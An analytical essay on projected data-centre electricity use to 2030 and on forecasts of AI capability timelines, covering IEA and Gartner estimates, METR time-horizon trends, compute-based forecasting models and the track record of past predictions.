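In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook* in November raised this to about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is an average draw of about 114 GW. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that the new figure belongs to the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario. It is therefore a projection conditional on the policies that governments have announced, rather than a prediction.

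Gartner, a market research firm, expects faster growth. Bahi cites Gartner's estimates of 447 TWh in 2025, 565 TWh in 2026 and more than 1,200 TWh by 2030. The two organisations' estimates for 2025 differ by 8%, even though that year is over.

### How much of it is AI?

Operators seldom report how much of their electricity goes to AI, and many run AI and other work in the same buildings. But the AI share can be inferred from the IEA's growth rates. In Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, consumption by AI-focused data centres triples between 2025 and 2030, while consumption by conventional ones rises 40%. If AI-focused data centres used A terawatt-hours in 2025, the total for 2030 is:

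3 × A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950

This gives an A of about 169 TWh, or 35% of the total. If "triples" is rounded from a figure between 2.8× and 3.2×, the share is between 31% and 40%. AI-focused sites would account for 73% of the growth to 2030, which is consistent with the roughly three quarters that *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports from the November outlook.

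Gartner gives a lower figure, attributing 31% of the 2026 total, or 175 TWh, to servers designed for AI. This is a different measure from the electricity used by AI-focused data centres, which also contain storage and ordinary servers. Conventional data centres may also contain some AI servers.

Counting chips gives an even lower figure. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If Blackwell chips made up 40% of that computing power and the rest drew as much as H100s, the stock needed about 21 GW including overhead, or 185 TWh over a full year. But most of those chips were added during 2025. If the stock tripled that year, it averaged about 60% of its final size, so the chips used at most 110 TWh. Other equipment in AI-focused buildings probably accounts for part of the gap between 110 and 169 TWh, and older chips and less efficient cooling account for some of it.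 AI's share of data-centre electricity in 2025 was therefore between a fifth and two fifths, depending partly on what counts as AI.

### Why electricity grows more slowly than chips

The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, but the IEA expects data-centre electricity use to take almost five years to double. Ordinary factors explain most of the difference.

Newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's capacity figures imply a gain of about 1.34× a year from 2023 to 2025. Chung and colleagues found a similar improvement in their tests, where Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, typically used 35% less energy than an H100 for the same language task. Ordinary computing also makes up most of the total and grows only about 7% a year in the IEA's projection. Taking these one at a time:

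| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Electricity needed by those chips | 1.87× | 13 months |
| All data centres, if AI-focused use grew 1.87× and the rest 1.07× | 1.35× | 28 months |
| All data centres in the IEA's projection | 1.16× | 57 months |

The third row probably overstates current growth, because the IEA found that consumption by AI-focused data centres grew only 50% in 2025. If their consumption grew another 50% in 2026, total consumption would rise 22%, fairly close to Gartner's 26%.

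The rest of the gap comes from the IEA's assumptions about future growth. Its central projection is that electricity use at AI-focused sites will triple in five years, growing about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The IEA expects this slowdown because power equipment, grid connections and chip components are all in short supply. If electricity use at these sites kept growing 50% a year, data centres overall would use about 1,700 TWh in 2030 instead of 1,000.

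### Limits of the grid

Data centres can matter far more to a country or local area than their 3% share of world electricity in 2030 suggests. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed projects in Britain could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's present peak demand. *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports from the November outlook that in some of the main growth markets, demand from planned data centres would exceed today's peak if companies built them all.

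Lists of planned projects are a poor forecast, though. The IEA expects companies won't complete all of them, and says developers often request larger grid connections than their data centres need at first. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports a narrower, more useful IEA list of 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 GW. Running at 70% of capacity on average, they would use about 310 TWh a year. This is around four fifths of the growth in AI-focused consumption that the IEA projects for 2030, so the projection doesn't require many sites beyond those already proposed.

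Some developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. According to Kauf's presentation, 47 GW of gas power is planned at data centres in the United States. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the projects. A site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand, and gas turbines are scarce. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030.

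These limits would have to be severe to hold AI-focused growth to 25% a year. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, and shortages attract investment. But the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least until the end of 2027. That leaves only two or three years before 2030 for growth to speed up again.

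### Counting from requests or from buildings

The IEA and Gartner work from the top down. They estimate total electricity use from data on servers and facilities, then divide it between types of computing. A bottom-up estimate multiplies the energy used per request by the number of requests. Top-down totals are more reliable because buildings and servers are easier to count than requests, but they can't show what the electricity was used for.

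Bottom-up estimates of the electricity used for chat are very low. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data-centre consumption. Such estimates fall far below 110 to 169 TWh because they exclude training, experiments, video, agents and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

An estimate based on tokens covers more of AI's work but is less certain. Exponential View estimated that the world was using 5 billion tokens a second. If eight in nine of those tokens were new input and the rest output, Couch's figures would give an average draw of about 10 GW, or 88 TWh a year. If the mix were like the 50-turn agent's, which was mostly stored text, the draw would be only 1.5 GW, or 13 TWh a year. The higher figure would be plausible if developers used about half of their computing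 power for research. However, Couch's figures describe coding agents, and many of the world's tokens come from much smaller models.

Companies don't publish how many requests of each type they handle, so bottom-up estimates of AI's total electricity use today are poor. The bottom-up method is still the better way to estimate how much electricity a new use would add.

### Earlier forecasts missed in both directions

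In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used about 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy could use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by Jonathan Koomey, found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had greatly overestimated how much power each piece of equipment used, and then extrapolated from rapid growth in the use of that equipment.

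Extrapolating from internet traffic again overestimated electricity use in the 2010s. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, a 2020 paper in Science by Eric Masanet and colleagues, found that data centres' electricity use rose only 6% between 2010 and 2018, to 205 TWh, while the amount of computing they did rose more than sixfold. Servers became more efficient, and companies moved work from small, half-empty server rooms to large cloud data centres that kept their machines busier.

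Forecasts that electricity use would stay nearly flat were also wrong. In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, hardly more than in 2014. They used 176 TWh in 2023, according to the laboratory's later estimate, which Bahi cites. The laboratory's projection for 2028 runs from 325 to 580 TWh, a range whose width is reasonable given past forecasting errors.

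In April 2025 the IEA projected 945 TWh for 2030, and it says that growth in 2025 matched its expectations. But one year is too short to test the projection, because its main assumption is that growth will slow later in the decade.

Estimates for single requests have also changed. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT request used about 3 Wh, ten times the later figures. His estimate may have been reasonable for 2023 and since gone out of date, although people often cite it as an exaggeration. The technology improved quickly after he made it. Google says that the energy for its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which means the median prompt in May 2024 used about 8 Wh.

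Efficiency kept total consumption almost flat in the 2010s, but it may not do so again. The IEA says that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, much faster than in the 2010s. But AI-focused consumption still grew 50% in 2025, because people used AI more and moved to reasoning, video and agents. AI companies also can't repeat one large saving of the 2010s, the move to big, efficient data centres, because they already run their chips there.

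### Do the projections leave out agents?

Estimates based on the work that AI agents might do, instead of on planned data centres, can be much higher than the IEA's. By Bahi's rule, if a billion people each use E watt-hours a day, their average draw is E/24 gigawatts. At 2,150 Wh each, the estimate for a developer's day with coding agents, they would need 90 GW. That is more than all the world's data centres use today, and about four fifths of the IEA's figure for 2030.

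The IEA doesn't leave agents out entirely, however. According to Kauf's presentation, the projected consumption implies surging growth in new uses such as agents, since simple text could never use so much. At 150 Wh per task, the projected growth in AI-focused consumption would power about seven billion agent tasks a day. If the energy per task fell tenfold, it would power 70 billion, although much of that saving may go to longer tasks.

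Before 2030, a surge in demand for agents would probably raise prices and tighten usage limits more than it raised electricity consumption. If agents were valuable enough, companies might pay far more for electricity and build faster than the IEA assumes. They could shorten some delays by spending more, for example by buying on-site gas turbines, but they couldn't quickly get new transmission lines or chip factories. The IEA sees more room for higher total consumption after 2030, once today's investment in equipment and chip factories has eased the shortages.

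## How are these numbers combined into forecasts, and how have the forecasts fared?

The simplest forecast extends one line. METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues gives the current starting point, a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, and the number of doublings from one to the other is:

log₂(167 / 40) = 2.1

At the current pace, that takes about seven months. At the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, it takes 14. A company that wants to hand over a month of work will usually want better than even odds, though. GPT-5's 80% horizon was shorter than its 50% horizon by a factor of 5.5, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the factor was about ten. Counting from September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out, models would reach a one-month horizon on these dates:

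| Success rate | Doublings needed | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 | Spring 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 80%, with a factor of 5.5 | 4.5 | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 80%, with a factor of ten | 5.4 | Spring 2028 | Late 2029 |

The dates differ by up to two and a half years, although they all start from the same measurement. If the true horizon is 20 or 80 hours, each date shifts by only one doubling time.

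Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter. The horizon then reaches 167 hours in 7.0 months, instead of 7.4 if every doubling took 3.6 months, a difference that no current test could detect. But the shrinking doublings together take 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after three years. With steady doublings, it would be about 41,000 hours by then, or 20 working years.

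Cotra gives a reason to take the idea of an infinite time horizon seriously. Few tasks are inherently a year long, because people divide big software projects into pieces that take a few weeks. If that were always possible, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

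### From brains to budgets

Other forecasters try to explain the growth by combining several series. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and when a developer could afford it. The date depended on how quickly the cost per operation fell, spending on the largest training run rose, and algorithms improved.

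Cotra based the compute requirement on biology. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain does in its first 32 years, or roughly a billion seconds. If a brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, that comes to about 10^24. The highest anchor, about 10^41, was the computation done by animals' nervous systems over all of evolution. Several anchors in between were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network comparable to a brain. She weighed all the anchors and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

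The forecast is most sensitive to the choice of anchor, since the lowest and highest are 17 orders of magnitude apart. OpenAI passed the lowest with GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train but didn't transform the economy. The highest is 14 orders of magnitude above the training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

Cotra's growth rates were too low. She assumed that the cost of an operation would halve about every two and a half years, that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, and that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Under these assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.5× a year after 2025. Recent estimates of 5× for physical compute and 3× for efficiency give 15×. The remaining 14 orders of magnitude would take about 36 years at her rate and 12 at the recent one. Her spending level was closer, since GPT-6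 Astra's final run probably cost $700–900 million. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

### What if compute slows down?

Newer forecasting models often start from time horizons instead of comparisons with the brain. By some estimates, about half of the growth in horizons comes from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. If horizons grow tenfold a year, each half contributes a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

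Suppose that growth in training compute then falls from 5× a year to 2×. The effect depends on whether algorithms keep improving at the old rate:

| Assumption | Growth in horizons per year | Doubling time | From 40 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10× | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 5.2× | 5.0 months | 10 months |
| Both slow in proportion | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 17 months |

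The last row is plausible because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Parker Whitfill and colleagues applied that assumption to OpenAI's compute plans in a 2025 analysis and found that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. OpenAI has since raised its plans, so the delay would now be shorter, but the result shows how much a forecast can depend on the link between compute and better algorithms, which a single trend line leaves out.

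### Models in which AI speeds up research

The AI Futures Project's model includes the opposite effect. As effective compute grows, AI systems write more of the code for AI research and later choose better experiments, which speeds up that growth. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

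The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this milestone requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two weaknesses of that method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and forecasters disagree about how much faster than exponentially horizons should grow as effective compute rises. Different assumptions about this growth lead to vastly different dates.

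They now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1× means no help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. A simplified version needs only three inputs:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2× today, a doubling time of five months and 20× at the milestone. The logarithm of 19 / 1 to base two is 4.25, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which matter most:

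| Change | Months left | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2× | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4× | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| The milestone needs 32× | 25 | September 2028 |

The date is most sensitive to today's uplift, which is hard to measure. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4× on average. A METR trial found only 1.04× to 1.2×, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial unreliable now. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work, which biases the result downward. The survey's figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much time a tool saves them.

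The full model can also use revenue to set the milestone. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because the methods share the rest of the model. Each forecaster chose the weights and many of the inputs for their own overall forecast, and the medians were far apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

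Small changes in the inputs had already moved these dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. He had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and had lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. The second change reflected his judgement of how impressive Opus 4.6 was. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast forward by more than six months.

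### Why four rising lines aren't four pieces of evidence

Training compute, capability, revenue and chip purchases have all grown quickly, but they depend on one another, so growth in one is not independent evidence of growth in the others. More compute helps developers build more capable models, customers pay more for those models, and developers spend the revenue on more compute.

Revenue growth has been speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in the first part of 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about 10× a year, becoming a larger part of the total relative to OpenAI, which had been growing 3× to 4×. This effect would end once Anthropic made up most of the total,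 and the overall rate would then depend on whether Anthropic could sustain its own.

Because of this loop, the series are also likely to fall short of forecasts together. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three trends a 10% chance of stalling next year. The chance of all three stalling would be only 0.1% if the trends were independent, but it could be close to 10% if a fall in revenue would also stop the other two. A combined model that samples each input independently will therefore make both very slow and very fast outcomes look too unlikely.

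### The case for slowing down

Investment is the most obvious limit. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) pointed out that even the existing rate of progress required a pace of investment that might be unsustainable. Epoch AI's projections already imply slower growth in spending. Stewart gives them as $770 billion of capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. If the 2027 figure is only slightly above $1 trillion, spending would grow 1.3×. With performance per dollar improving 1.49× a year, the computing power that companies buy would grow 1.9×, compared with 2.5× recently. The leading developers could outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of its chips, but that share could not keep rising for long.

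Reinforcement learning may also have provided only a temporary boost, because developers can't keep multiplying the compute they use for it once it takes up much of the budget. Some forecasters therefore expected horizons to go back to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November data showed no sign of this.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence for a speed-up comes from a study inside Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

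The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

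METR then estimated how much of this was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

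That number depends heavily on which models the analysis includes. With models from all developers, METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4, and the same calculation gives 1.3 for AI's contribution. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic trains its models less specifically for benchmarks than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic's public models alone would also fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. The unreleased models make this explanation hard to defend.

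Public data on the whole industry support the lower figure. The record on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year, which is 1.4 times the 14-point trend. METR's time horizons have sped up even less, doubling about every 110 days compared with every 131 days earlier. Neither comparison rules out a larger acceleration at Anthropic, which may be ahead of other companies in using AI for research, but they make it risky to apply the 1.9 figure to the whole industry.

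Outsiders can't check the rest of METR's case because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR used free tokens from Anthropic but took no payment. Both the index and the conclusion concern tasks with clear answers, where progress has been fastest.

Code output is another sign of AI's effect on research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Doubling researchers' output would still speed up progress by less than a factor of two if they had to wait for chips to run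 their experiments.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which it defines as overall progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. The company wrote in its share prospectus that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risks but found it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold.

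### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

Cotra also points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, if one improvement takes six months and each later improvement of the same size takes half as long as the one before, the whole series ends within a year.

Whether this can happen depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli models the question with a fixed number of chips and researchers, so that only better software can speed things up. Progress accelerates indefinitely if both of these returns are above 1:

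- The efficiency return is the number of times AI's research output per chip doubles when cumulative research doubles.
- The capability return is the same number for the ceiling that the remaining human-only tasks place on research output.

If either return stays below 1, each round of progress eventually produces less than the next round requires. Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and the efficiency return at 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. A self-sustaining acceleration happens in 49% of simulations that allow for these uncertainties. The result depends most on the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The acceleration happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, and a shortage of them could stop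 the process even if both returns are above 1.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted material.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take AI's contribution to be 1.7×. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a contribution that large by November. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all the authors now expect AI systems to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

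They tried several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in AI systems' research judgement gives July or September 2027, while extending engineers' own estimates of uplift gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched 1.7× in November, the median was February 2027. Also requiring 1.2× in May moved the median later, because it implied a slower rise. The earliest date therefore depends almost entirely on a single estimate from METR. If the correct figure is 1.3×, their old model was close.

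### The record so far

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress since early 2025, but they have also made clear mistakes in the other direction:

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend, extended to September 2026 | March 2025 | 6-hour horizon | About 40 hours |
| AI 2027, SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI 2027, yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | April 2025 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
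| Epoch AI, models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | 2025 | About 30 | Public evidence is closer to 10 |
| Todd, FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cotra, 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November |
| Epoch AI, cloud companies' capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026 | February 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion |

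In METR's original paper, the trend reached a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. At the current pace, models will get there at least a year before that range begins. METR had noticed signs of faster growth in 2024 but had too few models to be sure. A four-month doubling time would have predicted about 25 hours for September 2026, much closer to the result.

Cotra's January forecast went wrong for a similar reason. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised this to 24 in case the faster recent trend was real. METR's estimate of a 131-day doubling time, published two weeks later, would have implied about 42 hours. Her range from the 20th to the 80th percentile was 15 to 40 hours, so the outcome was at the edge of what she considered likely.

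By contrast, AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred that year. It described AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027, with time horizons growing faster than exponentially. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace by the end of 2025. The 80% time horizon moved at 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which was the only one readers had in 2025. That curve contained an error, and the time horizon moved at 104% of the pace of the curve they had meant to draw.

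The scenario has looked better since. By August 2026 the authors put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, and in November they calculated that a 1.7× contribution from AI to research would be five months ahead of the scenario. Both are their own assessments, and the second depends on METR's estimate. The revenue forecast was too low throughout, even though the scenario was meant to be aggressive.

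The largest underestimates were in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He attributes his errors partly to averaging the trends from before and after 2024, and partly to treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, when it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

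Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, did worse than AI experts. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

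Epoch AI's spending projection was off by less than 1%, but it covered only the next quarter and companies that had already announced their plans. Epoch's projection of large training runs depended on how companies would choose to use their compute, and most of Anthropic's runs turned out smaller than expected.

Forecasters have also overreacted to recent results. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* substantially lowered the chance of AI able to do most human work before 2029. GPT-5 had reached a horizon of only 2 hours 17 minutes, when eight hours had seemed possible by August 2025. About a year later, the best horizon was around 40 hours. Cotra adjusted in the opposite direction in March 2026, after Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. On the current trend, it would grow from 40 hours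 in September to only about 80 by then.
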